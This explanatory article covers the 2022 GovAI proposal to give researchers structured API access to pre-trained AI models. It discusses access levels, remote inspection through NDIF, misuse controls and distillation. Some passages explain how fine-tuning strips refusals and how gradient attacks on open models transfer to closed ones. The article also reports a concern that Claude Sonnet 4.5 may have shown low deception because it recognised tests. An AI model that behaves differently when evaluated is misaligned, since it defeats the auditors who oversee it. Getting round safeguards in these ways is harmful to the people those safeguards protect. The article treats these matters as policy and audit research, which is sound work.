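# Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models: The Proposal to Give Researchers Structured Access to AI Models

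## The 2022 proposal and the problem it addressed

*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* is a policy proposal that Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Toby Shevlane published in April 2022 on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Oxford. It concerns the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US government was then planning as a way to give American academics computing power and data for AI research. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane predicted that much of the important research of the coming years would start from large AI models that companies had already built and would not let others copy. They therefore proposed that the NAIRR also give researchers supervised access to such models, which would stay on their hosts' machines.

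### The compute divide

Around 2012, a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its day, for a few thousand dollars on a desktop machine with two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation). By 2020, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost several million dollars. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison and found that the compute, or computing power, required for large-scale AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, while universities' share of such work had fallen sharply.

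Better hardware accounts for little of the growth in training compute. In *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to the British government inquiry of that name, Heim and Anderljung (2022) estimate that training compute for notable systems grew by a factor of 55 million over twelve years. The world's leading supercomputer improved by a factor of 245 in the same period. Companies made up the difference by buying and renting more chips and running them for longer. Universities mostly could not afford to do the same, and the resulting gap is known as the compute divide.

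The most careful measurement of this divide came two years later. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models and classed a model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute among its contemporaries. Academic labs produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams drawn only from industry produced around 81% in 2022. These figures exclude models that were notable only for their wide use, since including them could easily favour industry, where companies have the customers to make a model famous.

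Large models are expensive to run as well as to train. BLOOM, a language model released freely in 2022, needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory. Heim and Anderljung pointed out that a server able to hold it cost over $199,000 at launch. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the largest freely downloadable language models in early 2022 were 10 to 100 times smaller than industry's largest. Academics who wanted to study the larger models typically relied on access that a company controlled and might charge heavily for.

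The divide is still there. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud provider.

### The plan for a national resource

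According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), its co-directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, were among the first to call for a government remedy, in late 2019. In March 2020 the presidents and provosts of 22 universities signed an open letter asking for a "National Research Cloud". Congress responded in January 2021 with a law that set up a task force to plan one, under the name National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force began work that June, with members from government, universities and companies.

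The law describes the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students computing resources, data sets located alongside them, educational tools and user support. The list does not include trained models, and the early advocates did not press for them either. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), a white paper that Stanford HAI commissioned on the design, treated compute and data as the two bottlenecks and focused largely on how to open up government data safely. It proposed tiered access, in which researchers would get public data by default and apply, project by project, for anything more sensitive. It also proposed giving federal agencies subsidised computing in return for data they had never released. GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* later borrowed both ideas and applied them to models.

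There was already reason to doubt that computing time alone would be enough. In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, wrote in CSET's *AI and Compute* that the NAIRR was unlikely to match even the compute that major research centres already used. They thought academics could still do useful work with moderately sized models. But scholars who wanted to know how the largest models behave would need another form of access, and Lohn and Musser recommended that policymakers encourage the owners of large models to give access to "appropriately vetted researchers", while weighing the security of models with dangerous uses. They proposed no mechanism for this and doubted that hard rules were possible.

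### Models, weights and interfaces

A model of this kind contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the model's outputs fit an enormous body of data, and this stage costs millions of dollars. A pre-trained model is one that somebody has already trained in this way. Others can use it for many tasks, either as it is or after fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training on a smaller set of examples. Either option costs far less than the original training. Researchers call the most widely adaptable of these models foundation models.

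Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model without its developer's knowledge. The alternative is access through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the weights on the host's computers. The user sends a request, and the host runs the model and sends back the result. The host can therefore charge for, record or refuse any request.

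Under structured access, a provider lets people use or study a model while limiting what they can do with it. The term comes from Shevlane, who had made the general case for the approach earlier in 2022. Heim and Anderljung gave two examples. The provider of a text generator can notice that one customer is generating large amounts of political content, and the operator of a drug-discovery model can block any result whose predicted toxicity exceeds a set level. Neither control is available when users download the model's weights.

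Anderljung and colleagues predicted that academic research would move towards hosted models of this kind, and gave five reasons. Training a leading model from scratch had become too expensive for those with small budgets. Studying an existing model was cheap, and they estimated that one paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 used less than $100 of compute. Developers had strong motives to keep their weights private, since a model that anyone can copy is hard to sell and hard to police. An API would also spare academics the engineering needed to run a large model themselves. Finally, scrutiny of models suited academics because they tend to care more about understanding a system than shipping it, and worry more about the profit motive.

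The early evidence for the trend was mixed, and the authors conceded that the field was "still far from being in this paradigm". OpenAI had opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020, and dozens of research papers had used it. But the authors named T5, BERT and GPT-3 as foundations for academic work, and researchers could download T5 and BERT. Besiroglu and colleagues, including Heim, found that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, figured in about 3% of all papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. They expected academics to rely more and more on open models from industry and listed commercial reasons for companies to keep releasing them, but allowed that leading labs might withhold their best work. The two forecasts are compatible if companies release good models and keep the strongest, so the GovAI argument depends on how much that difference matters to research.

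### What the authors proposed

They asked three things of the NAIRR:

1. Build infrastructure for API-based research on large pre-trained models, with guards against misuse.
2. Let researchers spend their NAIRR compute budget on models they reach through an API, even when another organisation hosts the model.
3. Look for incentives that would lead technology companies, academics and government agencies to provide models through the API.

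The proposal centres on a platform with a single interface, through which researchers could use both models hosted on the NAIRR's own machines and models that developers preferred to keep on theirs. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the platform to support fine-tuning, interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) and easy comparison of several models' outputs, as well as questions and answers.

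The platform would be of little use without the budget rule. A computing grant normally pays for processor time, which does not help a scholar who wants to study a model hosted by a company. The second recommendation would let the scholar spend the same grant on queries to that model.

*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* predicted that the third item would be the most difficult, especially with private companies. Some developers might volunteer, out of scientific spirit or because outsiders would find flaws for them, and some might want the public trust that comes with independent vetting. The paper cited as a precedent the APIs that Facebook and Twitter had recently opened to let outside researchers examine company data. For other companies, it suggested payment, and strong cybersecurity to ease fears about intellectual property. The NAIRR could be firmer with government. It could offer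 agencies compute or data in exchange for their models, as in the Stanford plan, and the paper raised the possibility of compulsory access to high-stakes government systems. The NAIRR could also make it a normal expectation that models trained with its compute would appear on the platform.

"Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models" proposed three layers of control against misuse. Researchers could easily access most models but would have to apply for those with high potential for misuse. For certain models, the platform would restrict which queries and modifications it accepted. Staff would monitor use for suspicious patterns, such as the mass production of political text.

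The effect of these controls depends on the model. A company that sells access to its model through an API already keeps the weights private, so the NAIRR platform would add a new group of users and leave existing protection roughly unchanged. Models that academics train with public money would likely be released openly otherwise, so the platform would restrict access to them. Anderljung and colleagues were most explicit about this second case, writing that the NAIRR should take measures to keep models trained with publicly funded compute from criminals, propagandists and autocratic governments.

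*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* also proposed that the NAIRR start by hosting models that academics wanted to share with one another. Academics have less reason than companies to guard their models, and many want colleagues to build on them. Once the NAIRR had shown that the system worked, it could pursue models from industry and government. This order makes administrative sense, but it delays access to the models that motivated the proposal, since academics were no longer training the most capable systems.

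### From the blog post to Britain

Besiroglu and colleagues date the post to 11 April 2022, which fits the text, since its authors call Google's PaLM model new and expect the NAIRR Task Force's interim report in May. That report did mention APIs. It sorted the NAIRR's software into three levels, the highest of which would offer ready-made services, such as language processing and optical character recognition, to novices and to scientists from other fields. This treats models as tools for other work, whereas the GovAI authors also wanted researchers to study the models themselves.

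Heim and Anderljung, without Shevlane, replied on 30 June 2022. Their *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* repeated the three recommendations almost word for word and placed the proposed API on the task force's third level. The reply also named Lohn and Musser, whose similar claims the post had mentioned without naming them. It added a fourth recommendation, that projects receiving more compute should undergo more review.

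In the bottom tier, a researcher would describe the planned use and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would make spot checks. In the top tier, a project would follow the risk-management framework that the US standards agency NIST was then preparing, and go through an extended review with policies on how to publish and use the result. The NAIRR might also require outside audits or "red team" exercises, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the thresholds at some fraction of the compute used in the final training run of a leading model, with different figures for different fields. The task force had already proposed an ethics review of NAIRR research, and Heim and Anderljung added the idea of increasing scrutiny for projects that use more compute.

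"Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models" argues for using compute as the yardstick because performance tends to rise with it, capable systems can do more good and more harm, and there is no agreed measure of data quality to use instead. The yardstick is rough, however. The paper lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the leading models that use large amounts of compute, but CSET put its training at a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips, at a cost of probably tens of thousands of dollars. The paper also mentions that a drug-discovery tool could be used to design toxic substances. A small allocation can evidently produce a powerful model in a narrow field, which is why the paper calls for varying thresholds and for stricter rules in high-risk domains.

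Heim and Anderljung took the idea to the British government that summer, when its Future of Compute Review called for evidence. In their submission of 5 August, they asked the review to consider how best to support academic AI research in general, and whether money might help researchers more than computing time. They wanted any British compute fund to host models behind an API, partly so that outsiders could examine systems such as those public bodies use to identify suspected tax fraud. In a separate submission, *Future of compute review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), from a London think tank, Cambridge University and the AI company Anthropic, also suggested giving academics access to trained models through APIs.

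The review recommended a UK AI Research Resource in 2023 but contained little about risk. Heim and Anderljung then wrote a critical reply with Jess Whittlestone, Shahar Avin and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* argues that if public compute is partly meant to let academics scrutinise the world's leading models, access to the models that private labs have already built may serve that goal more directly. The five asked that the new resource provide API access to such models as well as compute.

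### The argument in four premises

The post refers to scrutiny, auditing and misuse. The terms "safety research" and "proliferation" describe the same argument more broadly. Safety research includes scrutiny and auditing, among much else, and proliferation is any spread of a model or its abilities beyond the developer's control, whether or not it causes harm.

The parts of the argument can fail separately. If developers release their strongest models after all, researchers can download them, and computing time is again the main thing they lack. If a public programme cannot get hold of the models, the case for hosted access may survive, but somebody else will have to provide it. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

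1. Developers will withhold the weights of their strongest models.
2. Researchers can do valuable work on a model through an API, and do it cheaply.
3. An API limits misuse of the model.
4. A public compute programme can obtain such models, or access to them, and offer them to researchers.

Conclusion: a public compute programme such as the NAIRR should offer researchers structured access to pre-trained models, in addition to computing power and data.

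## What researchers can do with a model they cannot download

The second premise of the GovAI argument is that researchers can cheaply do valuable work on a model through an API. An API can return a line of text or a full record of the model's internal calculations, depending on what the host has built. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the API and what the research requires.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access to a model using terms from software testing. A researcher with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. A researcher with grey-box access also sees some of its internal values. White-box access is unrestricted, so the researcher can read, alter and retrain every part of the model.

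### The ladder of access

A researcher can measure how a model behaves from its outputs alone. The study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, for example, needed only prompts and the model's replies. But outputs do not show how likely other replies were, so researchers cannot use them to calculate standard measures such as perplexity (how well a model predicts a given text).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Some APIs show the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, and let users change how the model picks among the candidates. Researchers need log-probabilities to compute perplexity. They can also use them to refine an attack, by checking whether a change of wording makes a forbidden answer more likely. Neither log-probabilities nor control over how the model picks tokens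 shows what the model would do after further training.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the ability to fulfil them often survives. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed the refusals almost entirely. A researcher who can fine-tune a model can therefore look for these hidden abilities, but not for the part of the model that produces them.

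To study how a model works internally, a researcher needs its activations, the values that its artificial neurons take as it processes an input. One common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some fact from the activations. Another is to switch off part of the model and see what changes. The most efficient searches for inputs that make a model fail use gradients, which activations alone do not provide.

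A gradient shows how a small change in an input or a weight would change a chosen score. An attack algorithm can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, rather than relying on trial and error. On language models, this often produces strings that look like gibberish, which human testers would rarely try. A researcher who receives gradients but not weights still cannot compare a model's weights before and after a developer's safety fix.

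Someone with the full weights can do all of this and keep the model indefinitely, but the weights do not come with the training data. Without that data, a researcher may be unable to tell whether a worrying answer was repeated from the data or generalised from it.

### What researchers say they need

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined which forms of access safety research depends on. They collected 66 papers, starting from the safety work that five AI companies and research groups had published since 2020 and adding papers that cited it. In 32 of them, the researchers studied a model their own organisation had built. Another 22 used downloadable models, six used an API, and six used a mixture.

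Five of the six API papers were evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves. No paper on interpretability, or on alignment (making models act as people intend), relied on an API alone. The search began with companies' publications, so the sample probably overstates how common in-house access is. Commercial APIs at the time offered little access to model internals, so the counts are good evidence of what APIs allowed in 2023 but weaker evidence of what an API could allow.

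Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. One could not study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour because they had no practical way to fine-tune a large model, and the largest open models were too costly and complicated to use instead. Another wanted to know how models keep track of variables, such as when a user says that x stands for a certain word, but the open models of the time did this too unreliably to be worth studying.

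Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were using. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had such training. A sentence of documentation would have prevented this mistake, but an API that returned every activation would not have.

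The interviewees agreed that interpretability requires the most access. One said, "you'd need everything". But another said that no interpretability technique was yet mature enough to run on the largest models, so in 2023 access was not the only obstacle. Researchers who evaluate behaviour were less limited by access, and several said that people who could only send prompts and read replies could still do much useful work.

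Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" that offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and better information about each model. They also asked for families of models that differ only in size or in training. Only trusted researchers with a demonstrated need would get access to the more sensitive functions.

### Why outputs are not enough for an audit

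APIs serve evaluation better than any other kind of research. But an audit uses evaluations to judge whether a system is acceptable, and Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone cannot support that judgement. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can show that there are none. The auditor's choice of prompts also shapes the result, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them. If the product includes a filter that blocks bad outputs, an auditor who sees only the final reply cannot test the model and the filter separately.

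Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a model that might pander to its users' politics. By asking questions, an auditor can only collect examples in which the model does not pander. An auditor with access to activations could test whether any classifier can use them to tell whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If none can, the model has not kept the information and cannot act on it. The logic is sound, but a capable model will almost always keep the information, because it has to be able to answer questions about the conversation. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

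Their evidence on attacks is stronger. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who ran a gradient-based algorithm on an open model and then tried the resulting text on the closed models. This shows that gradients are valuable, but also that a researcher with an open model and an ordinary API account can get part of the benefit of white-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests, treating them as the minimum for an informative audit and arguing that their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note the evaluation group Apollo Research's concern that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5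 might have shown a low rate of deception partly because it recognised the tests.

This weakens the GovAI post's suggestion that outsiders could use an API to "audit" models, unless the API offers much more than text. It doesn't refute the post's broader premise that API research can be valuable, which is a weaker claim than saying such research can certify a model as safe.

### How much access evaluators get

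The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. It mentions three standards a developer might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time | Standard in the Code |
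|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning and versions without safety training | System prompt, topics excluded from training data | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, sampling controls and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Methods of the company's internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
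| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards a custom objective | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The match is the authors' interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. The order of the access levels is also open to dispute. Two papers that Casper co-wrote classify ordinary fine-tuning differently. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues group it with white-box methods.

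Evaluators often get less time than even AL1 provides. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues also found no case of outsiders trying white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public documents and may have missed private arrangements.

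They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to contain the remaining risks. Deeper access can also make up for some of the lost time, because an evaluator who sees log-probabilities needs fewer samples to get a statistically reliable result.

The evaluators in these examples had the company's cooperation before release. A researcher who buys ordinary access afterwards is usually worse off, because the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do and request limits can make a sample too small. If the NAIRR offered only the access that any customer can buy, it would save researchers money without widening the range of work they could do.

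### Inspecting a model remotely

Anderljung and colleagues expected the objection that APIs are too restrictive. They wrote in 2022 that a host could let outsiders analyse a model's inner workings remotely without giving away its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, where the researcher can run any white-box method on the model but cannot copy it. Bucknall and Trager add that researchers do not always need to see the model's internal values. For example, a host could let them train a probe or switch off part of the model without showing them its activations.

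The main working example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University in Boston. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, supports it with a $9 million grant. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it runs an experiment:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that picks out a point in the model and states what to read or change there.
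2. NNsight, the accompanying software, records these steps as a graph instead of running them at once, and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF, which already has the model in memory, inserts the researcher's steps between the model's own and runs them together.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, a researcher gives a Llama 3.1 model the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to a high value. This inverts the meaning of the output, so that, for instance, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of code.

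Each edit in the graph has "getters", which copy values out of the model's calculation, and "setters", which write new values back in. An edit cannot write to any point that feeds into a value it reads, because that value would then depend on the edit's own output. Otherwise researchers can do almost anything they could do on their own machines, including computing gradients and running training loops.

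The graph also makes the service cheaper to run, because it keeps users' experiments apart and so lets many people share one copy of the model. Anthropic inspects its own models remotely with an in-house system called Garçon, which suggests that the approach works on closed models too. But Garçon runs whatever code the user writes, so for safety each user needs a separate copy of the model. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, NDIF was faster than an ordinary computing cluster for models with 3 billion or more, mainly because users did not have to wait for the model to load.

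NDIF's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows a small open model from OpenAI and an image generator, and NDIF offers to load other models on demand. Access is free, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, so by late 2026 both are well behind the leading models.

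Anyone can download the models that NDIF hosts, as is usual in research on internals. NDIF therefore saves researchers money and engineering work, but does not give them access to models they could not otherwise obtain. The savings may still matter a great deal. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. Much better open models were available by then. They suggest that researchers used weaker models because large ones were hard to run. Some researchers may instead have preferred small models because their methods worked on them, as Bucknall and Trager's interviewees suggested.

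NDIF does not provide access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo from July 2024, presented such access as a longer-term aim. Bau, who leads the project, proposed limiting how much data could leave the service, so that extracting a very large model would take months or years and be easy to notice. The service could also reveal a model's structure, which many companies keep secret. To send NDIF a request, a user first downloads an outline of the model that shows its structure without its weights. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees doubted that any such service could avoid revealing much of a model's structure.

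Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer where an evaluator's code and a company's model can run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools must probably become more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale, and current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Casper and colleagues also suggest bringing auditors to a secure room at the developer's offices, much as inspectors visit nuclear plants.

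### Models that change or disappear

A researcher who has downloaded a model can repeat an experiment years later, but one who uses an API can do so only if the host keeps the same version running. OpenAI, for example, retired its code-writing model Codex in 2023. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) observes that researchers benefit from studying older models after newer ones appear, but that developers often make the older ones unavailable.

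Changing a model without notice can do more damage than retiring it, because researchers may unknowingly compare results from different models. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees called it "hugely helpful" when OpenAI published a list matching the models in its papers to the names in its API. Bucknall and Trager asked developers to keep old versions available to researchers, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends clear and stable versions. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access lets outsiders repeat a company's tests, which makes it harder for the company to report only its best runs.

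Anderljung and colleagues did not discuss this problem in 2022. A public platform could keep old versions of the models on its own machines, but it would have to negotiate continued access to models that companies host. NDIF largely avoids the problem because its models are open. If NDIF closed, a researcher could save the graph of an experiment and run it on another copy of the same model.

### Whether API research is still cheap

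Anderljung and colleagues based the 2022 post's claim about cost on the GPT-3 bias study. They assumed that the study used 10,000 prompts and produced 10,000 outputs, each 20 tokens long, for a total of 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, that comes to $24, and they took $100 as an upper bound. They also estimated that the United States had about 19,000 doctoral students in AI, since about 4,700 graduated each year and a degree took about four years. Five $100 studies for every student would cost $9.5 million, about as much as one training run of Gopher, a language model that DeepMind built in 2021.

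The arithmetic is correct, but the study's prompts and replies were only about 15 words each. A doctoral student who worked on evaluations told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments "can get pretty expensive", especially when the results have to be statistically significant. By then, OpenAI already had a programme that subsidised access for researchers.

Costs rise in proportion to the amount of text. Many newer evaluations test agents, models that work through a long task in many steps, and one attempt can use thousands of times as many tokens as a question about bias. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and a study needs 1,000 attempts, the study would cost $6,000 at the 2022 price, and $9.5 million would pay for about 1,600 such studies instead of 95,000. Such a study is still far cheaper than training a leading model, but few doctoral students could pay for it themselves. The proposal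 to let researchers spend their NAIRR budgets on API queries therefore matters more for this kind of work than the $24 estimate would suggest.

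## Whether hosted access limits misuse and the spread of capabilities

The reasoning behind the third premise, that an API limits misuse, comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022).

### Lending a model without giving it away

Shevlane notes that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can copy it as a file and, with the right computer, use it to write essays or sort social media posts. A developer who fears misuse might publish only part of the information, but Shevlane argues that no partial release gives users only the harmless uses. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive, by withholding the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for the code online had full use of the model, while others could not use it at all.

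A developer also cannot take back what it has published, or stop recipients from passing it on. If the developer keeps the file and lends out the tool through an interface, it has several controls:

- It can vet users and give some of them more access than others.
- It can set rules by purpose. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.
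- It can filter and monitor requests, and cut off users who break the rules.
- It can change the rules later, for example to withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

All of these fail once a user has the weights, so Shevlane paired controls on use with controls on modification and copying. He was open to some modification. A host could approve and carry out a user's changes, or run a researcher's analysis on the model and send back the results, as NDIF now does with open models. He also suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use what. The NAIRR platform would be a publicly funded version of this hub.

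One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power among developers. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He added that giving everyone a copy does not distribute power in the way people assume, because each person can use the model freely but has no say over how others use it.

### Misuse through the interface

Anyone who hosts a model has to guard against users getting harmful help from it, someone obtaining its weights, and rivals copying its abilities by training another model on its outputs.

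Filters and monitoring make misuse harder but do not prevent it. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, some of whom relied on illicitly resold access to hosted models. Reselling defeats vetting because the host sees the reseller's account, not the person who bought access from the reseller. Other attackers used cheap open models, which have no host to vet users.

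Deeper access adds to the risk of misuse. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, a host that offers it has to check the proposed changes and the resulting model as well as individual requests. The safest API is therefore not the most useful for research. The operators of a research platform can manage this risk better than a commercial provider, since they know who their users are and what those users have proposed to do.

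### The LLaMA leak

Vetting users is much less effective when approved users receive a copy of the model. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

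Meta used only one of the controls on Shevlane's list for LLaMA, choosing who got access, though people sometimes cite the model's leak as a failure of restricted access in general. Because Meta gave those users the file, it could not monitor what they did with it or withdraw the weights once they leaked. With thousands of recipients, one careless or defiant person was enough to cause a leak. If Meta had hosted LLaMA instead, a dishonest user could have shared a password, but Meta could have cancelled it.

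A hosted model can still be stolen, since its weights sit on a server that an intruder might reach. If a public platform hosted its own copy of a company's model, thieves would have a second target. The GovAI design includes passing researchers' queries to the company's servers, which would avoid creating a second copy. This is one reason to prefer that option for the most capable models.

### Copying a model through its answers

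Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and academics use it too. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 and followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model did.

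Distillation gets around an API's main protection, which is keeping the weights private, because the copier trains on the model's outputs instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

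Anthropic alleged that a larger campaign followed. In a letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026.

In September the US government made the charge more broadly, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been on the market for only three months. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that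 the agencies accused Beijing of probably knowing about the distillation, but not of directing it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development.

These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter and a government competing with China. They are still good evidence that the traffic occurred, because Anthropic matched account data to particular companies and, in some cases, to named staff. They are weaker evidence of how much ability the copiers gained. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its factual accuracy. Newer campaigns target more useful material, such as step-by-step reasoning and tasks for further training. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, has nevertheless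 argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Shevlane proposed a quota on each user's queries as one defence, but the Alibaba figures suggest that quotas will offer little protection. The average fraudulent account made about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A quota low enough to stop such an account would also have stopped the GPT-3 bias study, which used up to 10,000 prompts, long before it finished.

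Academic research also resembles distillation in other ways. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for high volume, a narrow focus and repetitive prompts, and a well-designed evaluation has all three. The company has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, which fraudsters often exploit. The US agencies went further and suggested that companies quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web pointed out that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. This would be worse for a researcher than a ban, because it could corrupt a study's results without anyone noticing.

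A public platform could help here by vouching for its users. It would also be harder to abuse than a commercial API, since few fraudsters could get 25,000 fake academics approved through an application process. But it could not protect a model that the developer also sells to the public, because people distilling the model would keep using the commercial service.

### Which developers withheld their models

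The first premise was that developers would withhold the weights of their strongest models. This has held in the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their leading models only as hosted services, but not in China, where several leading companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

Anderljung and colleagues' commercial motive for secrecy is weaker for a company that is trying to catch up or has government backing, since it may care more about winning users. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with state support, and that China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees' Republican chairmen presented this as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese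 technology. Price and quality explain much of the adoption of Chinese models without such a plan, and the committees acknowledged that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative.

The investigation used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb has not paid a Chinese developer for this. The committees found total use hard to track, which is unsurprising because anyone can copy, alter and rename the models.

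Open-weight models have also moved closer to the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and at about three months, on average, in October 2025. Both estimates rely largely on benchmarks, which may overstate what distilled models can do. The latest comparison covers only one skill, building cyber exploits. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The two House committees concluded that the usual assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity.

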